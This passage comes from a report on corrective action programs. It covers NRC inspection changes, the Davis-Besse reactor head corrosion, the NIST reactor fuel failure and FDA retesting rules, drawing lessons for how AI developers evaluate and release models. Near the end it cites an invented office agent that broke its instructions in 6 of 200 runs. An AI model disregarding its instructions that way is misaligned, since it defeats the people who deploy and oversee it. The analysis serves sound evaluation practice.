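The count of Green findings isn't a reliable measure either. It depends on where inspectors draw the line between Green findings and minor ones, which the NRC generally leaves out of its reports. In 2013 the NRC's regions differed most in how many Green findings they wrote, and training in 2015 to make them more consistent was one reason the count then fell. King acknowledged this and relied less on Green findings in judging how plants were doing overall. Hanson and Baran had argued in favor of the team that the procedure produced the most findings, but that claim has the same problem. The total also included the yearly follow-ups,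 so it showed little about what the teams added.

The Commission has now approved a higher threshold. For safety equipment, a problem will generally count as Green only if it has made the equipment inoperable or unavailable. If an NRC inspector found the slow oil leak and the generator could still do its job, the leak would be minor. The plant would still have to fix it, but the NRC would no longer document it as a finding. Crowell pointed out some problems that used to appear in inspection reports will now appear only in the plant's corrective action program. The NRC is therefore relying more on these programs while spending less time checking them.

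### Overlap and deterrence

Caputo was right that the team reviews things others have already reviewed, but this is wasteful only if the second reviewer sees the same things as the first. Residents know the plant better than any visitor, and their workload was due to fall under King's plan, so they would have some time for the extra follow-ups. But they also work beside the same managers every day and may have come to accept a defect that everyone on site accepts, which is why Crowell wanted inspectors from elsewhere. Marzano (2026), in *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014*, made the related point that many brief contacts with a program do not add up to an assessment of it. Resident offices are also sometimes short-staffed. The NRC reported that seven fell below 90 percent staffing in 2025, although this was better than in earlier years.

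A second reader helps most when the first could have missed something for a reason that doesn't apply to the second. Two resident inspectors from the same office add less than one resident inspector and someone from outside it. For AI test findings, a second engineer from the training team would probably add less than someone with no stake in the release date.

Deterrence is harder to deal with, and the commissioners barely discussed it. Suppose a plant manager knows that an inspection team will come in the spring, so over the winter he has his staff reread closed records, and they reopen twenty that they closed too early. The team then finds nothing wrong and adds nothing to the count, although its visit prompted twenty repairs. If a plant's performance improved partly because of inspections like this, the improvement is a weak argument for ending them. King's other explanations for the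 improvement, including better maintenance and changes to the plants themselves, are also plausible.

Deterrence is also a convenient argument, because it can be used to justify any inspection that finds nothing. Plants already have resident inspectors and visits from INPO, the industry's own evaluator, so one more visit every few years may not change much. And a manager who fixes problems only before an inspection will now do so every three years instead of every two.

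### Better ways to measure an outside inspection

The NRC plans to review the effects of the changes by December 2028. Marzano asked for a second assessment in December 2029, after the first full three-year cycle, but the Commission's memorandum set no such date. The 2028 review will therefore probably come before teams have visited every plant under the new schedule. White findings are too rare for the review to rely on them. At the old rate of about 1.2 a year, the NRC would issue two or three in two years. If the cut doubled the rate, it would issue about five, but even at the old rate, about one two-year period in ten would have five or more.

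The NRC could learn more by having residents and a visiting team review the same closed records without seeing each other's conclusions. Caputo's complaint about repeated reviews would look right if the team caught little that the residents had missed, but if it caught a lot, the cut in hours would look hard to justify. The three-year schedule also allows a rough test of deterrence, because the time since the last team visit varies from plant to plant. If problems recur more often as that time grows, the visits are probably helping to prevent them. Plants differ in many other ways, though, so the NRC would need to follow them over several cycles.

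AI developers could test outside reviewers more directly. They could mix in records whose fixes they know failed, because they reran the model and saw the behavior again, and count how many of those records the reviewers refuse to close.

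## Two corrective action programs that failed: Davis-Besse and the NIST research reactor

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Staff had been reporting rust-colored boric acid on the lid for six years, and each time someone had found a reason to close the report. In February 2021, fuel partly melted in a research reactor in Maryland run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement laboratory. That reactor also had a corrective action program, but workers there had come to see the program as paperwork.

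### How close Davis-Besse came to an accident

The water that cools Davis-Besse's fuel is kept at about 2,150 pounds per square inch and contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. The lid of the reactor vessel, called the head, is 6.63 inches of steel with a thin stainless steel lining. Sixty-nine metal tubes, called nozzles, pass through the head, most of them for the control rods. The nozzle alloy resists ordinary corrosion but can slowly crack in hot reactor water.

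Nozzle 3 cracked all the way through and probably leaked for at least three or four years. The escaping water flashed to steam and left its boric acid on the head. Dry boric acid does little harm to hot steel, as engineers believed, but boric acid in solution is much more corrosive. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* (September 2002) reported that tests simulating nozzle leaks had indicated a loss of about four inches of steel a year. A leak too small for a plant's instruments to measure could cause this.

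Workers discovered the damage while repairing cracked nozzles during a refueling shutdown. Nozzle 3 tipped sideways, though more than six inches of steel should have held it in place. They found a cavity beside it, about 6.6 inches long and up to 5 inches wide, that reached down to the lining. The Energy Department called this a near miss in *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* and noted that the workers had found the cavity by chance.

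The lining was about 0.3 inches thick and was not designed to hold back the reactor's pressure alone. That pressure exerts about 43,000 pounds of force on a 20-square-inch patch, and the lining had bent. If it had burst, cooling water would have poured out of the reactor.

People disagreed about what would have happened next. Jan Strassma, an NRC spokesperson, told Ideastream Public Media (2002) that the emergency systems could have kept the reactor covered and cool, although this would have been a "significant challenge." David Lochbaum, a nuclear expert and critic of the industry, replied that, according to the NRC itself, those systems would not work at 82 percent of U.S. plants. The owner, FirstEnergy, said its analysis did not predict that the head would fail in the condition workers found it. That is somewhat reassuring about the day of the shutdown, but the corrosion had not stopped.

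After another plant found dangerous cracks in its nozzles in 2001, the NRC asked the most susceptible plants to inspect theirs by December 31. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until Davis-Besse's spring refueling, and agreed to a February 16 shutdown only after the NRC had begun preparing an order to shut the plant down.

### Six years of reports on the same deposits

In 1993, an association of plants with the same reactor design had estimated that a leak from a nozzle might corrode away about one cubic inch of the head's steel a year. At that rate, a cavity like the one at nozzle 3 would have taken many decades to form. The association also expected staff to notice boric acid on the head during their regular inspections, long before the damage became serious. The NRC agreed, so the case for accepting the risk depended on staff inspecting the head.

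This was hard at Davis-Besse because a structure above the head blocked the view, and inspectors had to push a camera through small drainage holes around the edge. Staff asked for larger openings in 1990. The plant canceled the request in 1992, saying its cameras were good enough. Staff asked again in 1994, and the plant put off the work at least 11 times.

A month after the discovery, FirstEnergy gave its own account of the earlier reports in its *Confirmatory Action Letter Response* (2002). That account largely agrees with the NRC task force's on the facts.

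In March 1994 an engineer reported that the plant had marked a commitment to inspect for nozzle cracking as complete, when it should have repeated the inspection at every refueling. Staff closed the report in May, reasoning that the existing boric acid inspections were enough and that the NRC had only recommended the more thorough kind. They also believed that the reactor's manufacturer had dropped the more thorough inspections from its safety evaluation. FirstEnergy's investigators later learned from the manufacturer's successor that it had not.

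In 1996 an engineer reported rust-colored or brown boric acid on the head. He wrote that he could inspect only 50 to 60 percent of the surface, that some of it remained covered in acid, and that it was hard to tell whether the acid came from a nozzle or from the flanges (bolted joints) higher up. The report was good because it stated what he didn't know. It stayed open for nearly three years. Staff then closed it, partly because they assumed that dry boric acid would not corrode the head. They had not done the inspection and evaluation that the plant's procedure required.

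By the 1998 refueling the acid deposits had grown, and more of the acid was reddish brown. Staff attributed the deposits to flange leaks in earlier years and the color to age, but the color came from rusting steel. The flange explanation was reasonable at first, since the plant had a long history of leaking flanges. But deposits from old leaks should have stopped growing once the leaks stopped, and these kept growing even though inspectors found no flange leaks in 1996 and only minor ones in 1998.

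In April 2000, inspectors at Davis-Besse expressed astonishment on video at "mountains" of boric acid. An engineer noted heavy leakage that had not been there in 1998, described the deposits as red or brown, and recommended a detailed inspection. Staff wrote two reports on the acid and graded both "Routine". If they had graded them as significant, Criterion XVI would have required the plant to find the cause.

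In a note, an operations reviewer assigned one report to cover the effect of the acid on the head and the other to cover "the hardware issue of leaking flanges". The reviewer thus attributed the acid to the flanges before anyone had investigated. The reply to the flange report didn't evaluate corrosion or consider any other source of the acid. According to the reply to the other report, cleaning had removed the acid and nobody had seen damage. In fact, acid remained near the center of the head, and the NRC task force found no sign that anyone had inspected that area afterwards.

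In another record from the same shutdown, staff wrote that there was a high probability of a leak at position G9, because the acid lay only underneath the flange there and not on its sides. This was the right place, as G9 is nozzle 3, but nobody documented whether the water might be coming from the nozzle.

Staff had also already seen the assumption about dry acid fail. They had run the plant with a leaking vent connection on the same head until 1993, because they expected negligible corrosion, and then found that more than an inch of steel had corroded away. In 1998 boric acid attacked three nuts on a valve in the reactor's cooling system. One was 30 percent dissolved, another was 93 percent dissolved, and the third was gone. The plant responded with an hour of training on the signs of corrosion, but some of the people who later cleaned the head did not attend. Some who did attend still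 did not realize that red or brown deposits meant rusting steel, although this was on the test. The hole in the head was probably already well advanced in May 2001, when a Davis-Besse engineer presented the lessons from the valve at an industry workshop.

AI developers can make the same mistake. A team that has blamed one odd result on a bug in the test environment can easily blame the next one on the same bug, even after someone has fixed it.

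### Why nobody connected the reports

The leak had other symptoms elsewhere in the building that houses the reactor. Staff noticed them and responded to most of them energetically.

| Symptom | What the plant did |
|---|---|
| Boric acid coated the air coolers | Cleaned them 28 times between November 1998 and May 2001 |
| Boric acid and rust clogged filters on the leak-detecting radiation monitors | Changed the filters weekly or even daily instead of monthly, moved the sampling points, and installed extra air filters |
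| Clogged monitors threatened to force a shutdown under the plant's license | Asked the NRC to relax the requirement, which it did in November 1999 |
| One channel of the monitors clogged more easily than the others | Removed it from the system in November 2001 |

These steps kept the plant running but made the evidence less visible. Cleaning the air coolers became so routine that the engineer in charge requested the next cleaning as soon as one was finished, and other maintenance crews scheduled their visits around it. Yet the number of cleanings was a measure of the leak. Similarly, an AI developer might install a filter that stops a model's harmful outputs before users see them. The filter protects users, but the developer should still count how often it triggers.

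In the spring of 1999 the plant repaired what it thought was the main source, a set of leaking relief valves. The leak rate fell, but it stayed at three to five times its earlier average. Laboratory analysis suggested that the rust in the filters came from a very small steam leak. Staff looked for the source, didn't find it, and closed that report too. A 2001 report mentioned a plan to find the leak, but did not assign anyone an action that the plant could track.

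The plant's license weakened its incentive to keep looking for the source of the leak. It allowed up to about a gallon a minute of leakage from unidentified sources, but none through the reactor's pressure boundary, which includes the nozzles. If staff had traced the leak to a nozzle, the plant would have had to shut down at once. Such a rule can discourage a search even if nobody decides to avoid one. An AI developer would create a similar incentive if it forbade release with certain kinds of confirmed findings but allowed release with unexplained failures.

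The plant also had fewer people who might have noticed the connection, as its engineering staff fell from 218 in 1991 to 123 in 2001. Three different engineers were responsible for the reactor cooling system between 1995 and 2002, and the engineer who coordinated the boric acid program also looked after several other systems. The plant kept few of that program's inspection records and did not analyze them for trends. Some engineers saw little value in the inspection checklists and did not finish them.

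According to Nuclear Engineering International, FirstEnergy acknowledged that its staff had recognized every sign but not what the signs meant together. The company said it was unclear whether the signs could have led it to the problem in time to prevent significant damage. John Grobe, an NRC official, thought that finding the problem earlier would have prevented damage on the scale of Davis-Besse's. Grobe's view is more convincing, because the task force judged that the lessons of the corroded valve should have led staff to the damage by spring 2000, when the nozzle had probably been leaking for only a year or two.

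In its May 2002 presentation *Root Cause Analysis of the Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, FirstEnergy summarized the root cause as "inadequate inspection" of the head. This is true but incomplete. Nobody could see the center of the head properly, but the inspectors had seen and recorded enough to justify a better look. The people who answered their reports repeatedly concluded that one was unnecessary.

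### Reviewers who read only the paperwork

Several people who had not written the replies had a chance to stop them. A supervisor signed off on an inadequate reply in 2000. The plant's quality assurance auditors reviewed the cleaning of the head that year and praised the engineers' "noteworthy persistence". They had read the condition report, but had not looked at the head, watched the work or seen the videos. But someone had taken the cleaning equipment away after the first day without asking the engineer who led the job, and the head went back onto the reactor on schedule.

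Other checks also failed. The plant's senior managers chose the topics for the review before restart, and they did not ask about the remaining acid because they did not know how much there was. In 2001, a safety review board pointed out that an active leak was fouling the air coolers, but staff already knew this. Someone raised a concern about how thoroughly workers had cleaned the head, but the employee concerns program apparently never processed it. A separate group of safety engineers had examined the plant's response to the leak in 1999 and found weaknesses, but the plant did less to find leaks at the next refueling than before. The plant disbanded the group in 2000 and gave its duties to the quality assurance staff.

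NRC inspectors made similar mistakes. In 1999, five consecutive NRC inspection reports discussed the leak or its symptoms. In 2000, an inspector reviewed a related report, about acid that prevented staff from inspecting the head's bolts, and judged the corrective action appropriate. The senior resident inspector learned of the deposits on the head at the start of that shutdown but did not tell his supervisor or follow up. The NRC regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer, and its regional managers were busy with plants they thought were worse.

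These failures suggest that independent review alone would not have saved the reactor vessel head. The auditors were independent of the engineers but relied on the engineers' account. They would have learned more from a single photograph of the head after cleaning than they did from the condition report. A reviewer who closes an AI test finding after reading the training team's description of the fix would be in much the same position.

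### What the NRC changed

The task force gave NRC managers 51 recommendations, and the managers' review team endorsed all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. Several were about reactor leaks. Others were for better inspection of long-standing problems, corrective actions spread over several refuelings, and postponed modifications such as Davis-Besse's access openings.

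In September 2003 the NRC revised its procedure for inspecting corrective action programs. It strengthened the routine reviews by resident inspectors and added reviews every two years of long-standing issues and of how plants use news of failures elsewhere. The NRC still labels parts of the 2026 version as commitments from that revision, including the search for trends outside the corrective action program and the visiting team's five-year review of slow problems such as boric acid buildup.

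The five-year review would have helped at Davis-Besse if a team visiting in early 2001 had chosen boric acid as one of its issues. The team would have read the reports from 1996, 1998 and 2000 together, and could have asked why deposits attributed to old leaks were still growing. But it would have had to choose that issue from thousands of records and doubt an explanation that the plant and the NRC's own inspectors had accepted for years.

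The review of outside experience became optional this year, although the task force had listed failure to learn from other plants among its three main reasons why nobody prevented the damage. For example, Davis-Besse's staff were generally unaware that at two other plants in 1987, boric acid had corroded steel far more than expected because the acid was wet.

### A program its workers distrusted

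The NIST Center for Neutron Research (NCNR) runs a reactor that supplies neutrons for experiments and generates no electricity. On February 3, 2021, as operators restarted it after refueling, a fuel element overheated and partly melted. The element had come loose because staff had not latched it properly.

The center's staff later described their corrective action program at the time as ineffective and poorly implemented. The NRC issued a Confirmatory Order, which makes a licensee's agreed commitments legally binding. The order required the center to rebuild the program based on its leaders' proposals and maintain it as part of its license.

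In slides for other research reactor operators, NCNR explained why this was difficult. Like other research reactors, it lacked the resources for a program as large as a power plant's. Davis-Besse had 123 engineering staff even after years of cuts. NCNR's old program had also taught workers to see the system as "at best, a paperwork exercise" and at worst a way for management to punish them.

The center set up a smaller program with four levels, which took effect in March 2023. Each level adds to the one below it, so more serious problems get deeper investigations and most problems do not need a root cause analysis. At every level, staff record the facts, evaluate the problem, fix it, check the fix and document the result, in that order. The staff wanted the threshold for reporting to be "as low as reasonably achievable," a phrase from radiation protection. They planned initial and recurring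 training so that workers would waste less effort.

Two of the design choices would have helped at Davis-Besse. The first is to grade each problem by fixed triggers that leave as little as possible to judgment. If Davis-Besse had automatically raised the grade whenever the same deposit appeared at two refuelings in a row, the reports from 2000 could not have been graded "Routine". But the trigger has to be something a person can observe. A rule that raised the grade only for significant corrosion would have done nothing, because the staff were convinced there was none.

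The second is that the center tries not to make the person who finds a problem fix it too. Davis-Besse often assigned the fix to whoever had reported the problem, and overloaded engineers did not always report what they found. The center's approach removes that penalty for reporting. It also requires reports that are clear enough for someone else to understand the problem and act on it.

In its first year the program had trouble that a larger organization might have handled more easily. The staff warned that a glut of reported problems threatened to overwhelm the system, partly because people disagreed about what the system was for. The glut also suggests that workers had left many problems unrecorded before. Staff didn't yet have the skills or resources to analyze causes and write clear problem statements, and their criteria for closing a record were weak, all of which caused delays. Some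 colleagues still felt that paperwork was not real work, after what the slides call "generations of loose and fast operation".

A low reporting threshold is therefore risky while an organization is trying to regain trust in its program. If workers report more and then wait months for an answer, they can reasonably conclude that nothing has changed. The center might have done better to limit the first months to problems it could answer quickly, but it would have missed some serious ones, and the order did not allow it to return to a weak program.

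The center had outside consultants audit the new program and planned to compare it with programs at other facilities. The center's account dates from the first year and comes from the people who built the program, so it is better evidence about the difficulties than about whether problems have stopped recurring.

The slides also claim that a corrective action program is "generally self fixing" if managers give it enough importance. This is probably true of a program whose users have given up on it, since workers won't take it seriously if their managers don't. But managers at Davis-Besse paid close attention to the clogged coolers and filters, and they believed the program was working well until the hole was found. They needed someone to question the explanations they had accepted.

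### Finding each failure from the outside

An outsider could have found Davis-Besse's problem by reading its records. The 1996 report stated that nobody could see much of the head, later reports showed the deposits growing, and the replies gave reasons that a skeptical engineer could have checked. Staff closed these reports wrongly, and a second reader with access to the videos would probably have caught the error.

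This would have worked much less well at the NIST reactor, because workers who expect paperwork or punishment leave things out of the records. An AI developer whose testers file few findings should therefore compare the official list with the testers' notes and messages, and ask them what they saw but did not report.

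## How drug makers investigate a failed test or a deviation

A US drug maker may not ship a batch until its quality unit, the group with authority to approve or reject product, has reviewed the batch's production records. At least once a year, the company must also review each product's investigations, complaints and recalls. The drug rules therefore require independent review and a form of trending, the two features missing from Criterion XVI, but they have no section on corrective and preventive action.

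### A duty to correct, without the name

The FDA issued the rules in 1978 as Part 211 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The device rule changed this year, but the eCFR's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (1978), the government's continuously updated online text, lists no amendments since 1978 to the sections on the quality unit and on investigations.

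The main rule is Section 211.192, which requires the quality unit to review and approve all production and control records before the company releases a batch. If a batch fails a specification or the records contain an unexplained discrepancy, the company must investigate thoroughly, even if it has already shipped the batch. It must extend the investigation to any other batches and products that may share the problem, and record its conclusions and follow-up in writing. The regulation itself requires drug makers to look for other affected products, whereas nuclear plants look for the extent of a condition because NRC inspectors expect it.

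Section 211.22 gives the quality unit authority to approve or reject ingredients, containers, labels and finished drugs, and to make sure the company has fully investigated any errors in production. The unit also approves or rejects every procedure that affects the drug's quality.

Section 211.180(e) requires a yearly review of a representative number of batches, including rejected ones, along with complaints, recalls, returned drugs and the investigations done under section 211.192. The company then decides whether to change the product's specifications or how workers make it. Because each review covers only one product, a faulty mixer used for ten products could account for one failure in each of ten reviews, and each failure could look like chance. To catch the mixer, the company also has to sort its records by machine.

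None of these sections explicitly tells a company to remove the cause of a problem. A footnote in FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) describes the need for corrective and preventive action as implicit in section 211.192's requirement to investigate. This is a sensible reading, since an investigation without any follow-up would be pointless, but the guidance is not binding. The FDA's separate 2024 rules for medical gases make the duty explicit. In the text that CustomsMobile (2024) reproduces, a firm must "thoroughly investigate and take appropriate corrective actions", whereas the rule for ordinary drugs still mentions only "followup".

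The international guideline Q10, ICH's *Pharmaceutical Quality System* (2008), is more explicit, though it is only guidance. It lists CAPA as one of four elements of a quality system, alongside monitoring, change management and management review. According to *New CAPA Guidance Published*, an industry summary, investigations under Q10 should look for the actual cause and give the company a better understanding of its product and process.

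### An invented deviation: the mixer that stopped early

Suppose a company's written procedure for making a blood pressure tablet requires workers to mix the powder for 20 minutes. During one batch the power dips, and the mixer stops after 12 minutes. The operator sees the light that normally means the cycle has finished and sends the powder to the tablet press. Three days later, someone in the quality unit reviewing the batch record sees the short mixing time on the mixer's printout. Drug makers call this kind of departure from a written procedure a deviation.

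The quality unit first contains the problem by quarantining the tablets and asking the factory either to stop using the mixer or to have someone time it with a stopwatch.

The quality unit then investigates with production, maintenance and engineering. The FDA wrote its list of what a report should contain for failed laboratory tests, but the list also suits this case: why the company is investigating, which manufacturing steps could have caused the problem, what the documents show, whether it has happened before, and what the company has done about it. The investigators find that the mixer's controller treats a power dip as the end of a cycle. They also find two earlier reports of short mixing on the same machine, which the company closed after retraining the operator.

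How far investigators should look depends on the cause. In *United States v. Barr Laboratories, Inc.* (1993), Judge Alfred Wolin of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey distinguished faults in the process from faults in a machine or a worker. If 20 minutes of mixing were too short, the investigators would check other batches of the same tablet and other drugs made in a similar way. Here the machine is at fault, so they check everything that has passed through it. In the old printouts they find a second short-mixed batch, which is already in pharmacies. If that batch fails a specification in the company's approved application, the company has three working days to send the FDA a field alert report.

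The company rejects the quarantined batch as a correction. As a corrective action, it replaces the controller with one that sounds an alarm and locks the mixer when the power dips. As a preventive action, it installs the same controller on its coating machines, which have never failed.

Each change creates more to check. The FDA's questions and answers on manufacturing records say that if a company changes a mixing time, it must update every affected procedure, including the master production record (the standard instructions for making the drug). A second person must independently check that record, and the quality unit must approve the new procedure. EUPATI's *Pharmaceutical Quality System (PQS)*, a training text, adds that the company should have a high degree of assurance that a change has no unintended consequences. For example, a new alarm could be so sensitive that operators learn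 to silence it.

The company then needs to check whether the new controller works. Section 211.192 doesn't mention an effectiveness check, though Q10 calls for performance indicators to monitor how well the quality system's processes work. In this case the quality unit decides to read every mixer printout for six months. This is better than counting new deviation reports, because operators who were wrongly blamed twice may have stopped writing them.

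The quality unit's strongest power is that nobody may ship the tablets until it has reviewed their records, which must include the investigation. Its power over the rest of the work is weaker, because section 211.192 does not stop a company from making and selling new batches while the corrective action is still open. The factory could keep using the stopwatch for a year while the new controller remained on a purchase list. A developer that releases an AI model with a promise to fix a finding later similarly gives up the leverage of withholding release until the fix is made.

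### Was it the laboratory or the factory?

An out-of-specification result is the closest thing in the drug industry to a failed AI test. A chemist measures a sample and gets a number outside the limits while a valuable batch waits for approval. The FDA first issued its guidance on these results in 2006. According to the agency's notice, the 2022 revision made modest changes, updating the terminology and clarifying how to treat outliers and averages. The guidance covers chemical testing, including by outside laboratories, but largely leaves out biological assays, which vary more.

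A company has to investigate even if it has already decided to destroy the batch, because the same cause may have affected other batches. The investigation starts in the laboratory. The analyst keeps the solutions used in the test and tells a supervisor, who should not assume a cause in advance. The supervisor goes over the method with the analyst, examines the raw data, checks the calculations, instruments and reference solutions, and compares the method's performance with how it has performed in the past.

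The supervisor can use the kept solutions to test specific explanations. If the instrument may have malfunctioned briefly, the laboratory can run the same solution through it again. If the drug may not have fully dissolved out of the tablet, the laboratory can extract it for longer. To do the same, an AI tester needs the exact model version and settings that produced the bad output.

Two of the FDA's rules for this stage keep laboratories from acknowledging errors only when a result is bad. An analyst who spills a sample should record it at once and stop, rather than finish the test and report the spill only if the result is bad. If a reference solution shows that an instrument has drifted, the laboratory should set aside all the data from the suspect period, including favorable results.

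The company may throw out a failing result only if it has documented an event during the test that can reasonably explain the failure. Davis-Besse's staff would have had trouble meeting that standard, since they closed reports by blaming flanges that nobody had shown to be leaking. The FDA also expects laboratory error to be rare, so a company that finds it often should look for poor training, badly maintained equipment or careless work, and correct the cause.

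### Testing until something passes

If the laboratory finds no error of its own, the quality unit opens a full investigation. It reviews production with every department that could be involved and considers whether the problem also affects batches already on the market. It may also order more tests, the step where companies are most tempted to cheat.

Suppose a batch is so poor that each test has only a 30 percent chance of passing. One test will catch it 70 percent of the time. If the laboratory tests up to ten times, stopping at the first pass, it will get a pass 97 percent of the time. It can then discard the failures, and its records will show a good batch. FDA inspectors have found companies doing this, and the agency calls it "testing into compliance".

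The FDA allows retesting, but it recommends that a company set the maximum number of retests in writing beforehand, based on how variable the method is, and not change the number after seeing the results. The company's retesting plan will often assign the retest to a second analyst, who should be at least as experienced as the first. When the laboratory reaches the limit, testing stops and the company evaluates the batch. If the results are unsatisfactory, it must reject the batch or hold it for further investigation. To go past the limit, the company should first write a plan for the extra tests and get the quality unit's approval.

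If the company finds no error in the first test, passing retests do not cancel the failing result, and the quality unit has to consider every result. An outside laboratory that finds no cause for a failure should also give its customer all the results.

Retesting is only one way to make a bad number go away, and the FDA sets limits on the others too.

| Technique | When the FDA accepts it | What the FDA objects to |
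|---|---|---|
| Retest: test more of the original sample | To investigate a suspected instrument or handling error, within a limit set beforehand | Repeating the test until it passes |
| Resample: take new units from the batch | When evidence shows that the original sample did not represent the batch | Replacing a sampling method known to be inadequate without the quality unit's approval |
| Average: combine several results | When the written method defines the result as an average, and the first test used it too | Averaging the failing result with later retests |
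| Outlier test: use statistics to identify an extreme value | Sparingly, for biological assays that vary a lot | Throwing out a failing chemical result |

Averaging test results can hide a borderline batch or unreliable measurements. Suppose a drug must contain 90 to 110 percent of its labeled strength. If the first test gives 89 percent and two retests give 90 and 91, the average is 90, which is within the limits. But the retests suggest that the first result was about right and that the batch is barely acceptable at best. Results of 80, 85 and 105 percent also average 90, but they vary too much for the laboratory to trust its measurements.

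### When nobody finds the cause

If the company shows that the laboratory made a mistake, it can ignore the failing result in judging the batch, though it must keep the record. If it confirms that the batch is bad, it must reject the batch and extend the investigation to other batches. If it finds no cause and can't confirm that the batch is bad, the quality unit must give the failing result full consideration but may still release the batch.

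In one FDA example, a drug's strength must be between 90 and 110 percent, and the first result is 89.5. Seven retests of the same sample give results between 98.8 and 99.1. The laboratory finds no mistake, the production records show nothing unusual, the process has a good history, and the batch's other tests agree with the retests. The quality unit might reasonably conclude that 89.5 was not the true strength. If the quality unit decides that something other than manufacturing caused the bad result, the company still has to work out how to prevent an error that its first investigation missed.

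This comes close to calling the first result an outlier, which the FDA doesn't let a laboratory do for a chemical test based on statistics alone. The difference is that the quality unit has to find that the production records, the other tests and the product's history all support the same conclusion. The 89.5 also stays in the file, where an inspector can question it. The FDA tells the unit to err on the side of caution.

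The argument also works only if the sample is well mixed, so that all eight tests should have measured the same number. It wouldn't work for a test of whether individual tablets contain the same dose, because one tablet can be weak and the next seven fine, and all eight results can be correct. The FDA therefore rules out outlier tests there. The invented office agent that broke its instructions in 6 runs out of 200 is more like the tablets, because its 194 good runs don't show that the six bad ones were measurement errors.

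### United States v. Barr Laboratories

Barr Laboratories made generic drugs in Northvale, New Jersey, and Pomona, New York. In 1989, FDA inspectors criticized it for, among other things, not investigating failures or explaining its retests. They returned in 1991 and again in February 1992, when they listed 75 criticisms at Northvale and 47 at Pomona, many of them repeated from earlier inspections. Barr sued the FDA that April over what it saw as ad hoc regulation, and the government sued Barr in June. Judge Wolin, who handled both cases, ruled in February 1993 on whether to restrict Barr's products while the case went on.

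The government argued that a batch fails whenever one test falls outside the limits and the company can't invalidate it. Barr argued that a bad result counts as a failure only after further testing confirms it. Wolin thought the government's view extreme, since it would fail a batch over one bad tablet in a million. But he also held that a company could not respond to a bad result mainly by retesting. It had to review the analyst's work first and document each step. More serious problems, such as several bad results or a product mix-up, required a formal investigation that went beyond the laboratory. Every investigation had to take place within 30 business days of the problem.

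Under Barr's written procedure for chemical tests, two more analysts retested a failed sample if the laboratory found no error. If both results passed and the average of all three was within the limits, Barr released the batch. Wolin rejected this two-out-of-three rule, even though other companies used it, because the right number of retests depends on the history of the product and the batch. In ordering the recall of one batch of a painkiller, he wrote that he was not satisfied with a 66 percent chance that the passing results were the true ones. His conclusion was sound, but the share of tests that pass is not the probability that the batch is good. That probability also depends on how precise the test is and how often the factory makes bad batches.

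An FDA inspector testified that passing three out of four tests, or five out of six, would not be enough to overcome the one failure, but that seven out of eight possibly would. The FDA's example of the 89.5 percent result has the same ratio, with seven passes and one failure. Neither the court nor the agency made that ratio a rule.

Barr tested ten aspirin and codeine tablets from one batch, each of which should have scored between 85 and 115. One scored 64.8 for codeine, and a company could go on to a second round of testing only if no tablet scored below 75. Barr tested fifty more tablets anyway, found all of them within the limits, and released the batch. Wolin ordered a recall despite the fifty passes. The product had already had trouble with uneven doses, and Barr had no reason to think that the first ten tablets were unrepresentative.

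The government wanted Barr to recall fifteen batches, and Wolin ordered it to recall twelve. Eight of the twelve had failed the first test and the retests, but Barr released them because a new sample then passed. Wolin accepted the passing retest of a batch of propylthiouracil tablets and did not order its recall, because Barr had documented the analyst's errors in the first test and then retested with the correct standards.

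A company may study the batches it has already made to show that a manufacturing process is reliable. Barr had also left failing results out of such studies because later retests passed. Wolin held that a company may exclude a result only if a proper investigation has traced it to a mistake by an analyst or operator, so a passing retest is not enough. He also agreed that a process in which 10 percent or more of the batches fail needs revision. Leaving out unexplained failures would distort any trend analysis, because those failures are the ones most likely to have a cause in common.

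Wolin ordered Barr to stop distributing 24 products until it had completed new studies of how it made them. Barr could keep selling 15 others while it did the studies, as long as it retested existing batches by his rules. He refused to shut down the whole company, partly because it had improved a good deal since the lawsuit began, though he suspected the lawsuit had prompted the improvement.

A trial court's preliminary ruling does not bind other courts, but the FDA adopted much of this one. The agency sent a summary to its district offices and put relevant parts into its guide for inspecting drug laboratories, according to *Quality Control Lab Data Must Be Retained by Pharmaceutical Firms*, an article in the trade newsletter Pink Sheet. The 2022 guidance still cites the case as authority for not using outlier tests to invalidate chemical results.

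### How independent is the quality unit?

The quality unit has more formal power than most internal reviewers. It can stop a shipment, and the company must let FDA inspectors see the records behind the unit's decisions. But the unit's members work for the same company, which has an interest in shipping the product.

Part 211 does little to protect the quality unit from that pressure. Section 211.22 gives the unit authority and requires written procedures for using it, but doesn't specify whom the unit reports to. The nuclear rules go further by requiring that quality assurance staff be independent of cost and schedule. Q10 requires an independent quality unit because regional regulations do, and it gives senior management ultimate responsibility for the quality system. In practice, the heads of quality and production usually answer to the same executive at some level.

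From 1990, Barr's executive vice president of operations was also responsible for the quality assurance department. Wolin recorded this without comment, so his mention of it is not a finding that the arrangement caused the bad releases. Still, a quality manager at Barr who held back a batch would probably have annoyed the person who set his salary.

Moving the department might not have been enough, however. Barr's two-out-of-three rule was in the company's written procedures, and employees defended it in court. Under Part 211, the quality unit has to review and approve such laboratory procedures. Even a fully independent reviewer would have approved nearly every release if he had checked only whether it followed the procedure. The quality unit's most important decision was probably whether to approve the retesting rule, and that decision would have been easier to make before a batch was waiting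 for release.

Sometimes the separation fails more obviously. FDAnews quotes an FDA inspector's observation that someone outside the quality unit had reviewed and approved the manufacturing and laboratory records for a batch of lidocaine cream, an anesthetic, and had released the batch. The company's written procedure did not give the quality unit authority to approve or reject batches. An inspector can find this kind of failure by comparing signatures with an organization chart, but can't tell from signatures whether a reviewer felt free to refuse.

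FDA enforcement actions have often cited poor investigations. After the Barr ruling, an FDA official named Vogel told an industry workshop that inadequate responses to out-of-specification results were a common theme in many of the agency's major actions of the previous two or three years, according to Pink Sheet's *QC Lab Data Must Be Kept and Investigations Documented*. Nearly two decades later, *Production Record Review* counted 27 companies, 20 of them in the United States, that received warning letters citing section 211.192 in fiscal year 2011. It called that section the most frequently cited paragraph in warning letters. The usual complaint was that the company had not thoroughly investigated a failure to meet specifications.

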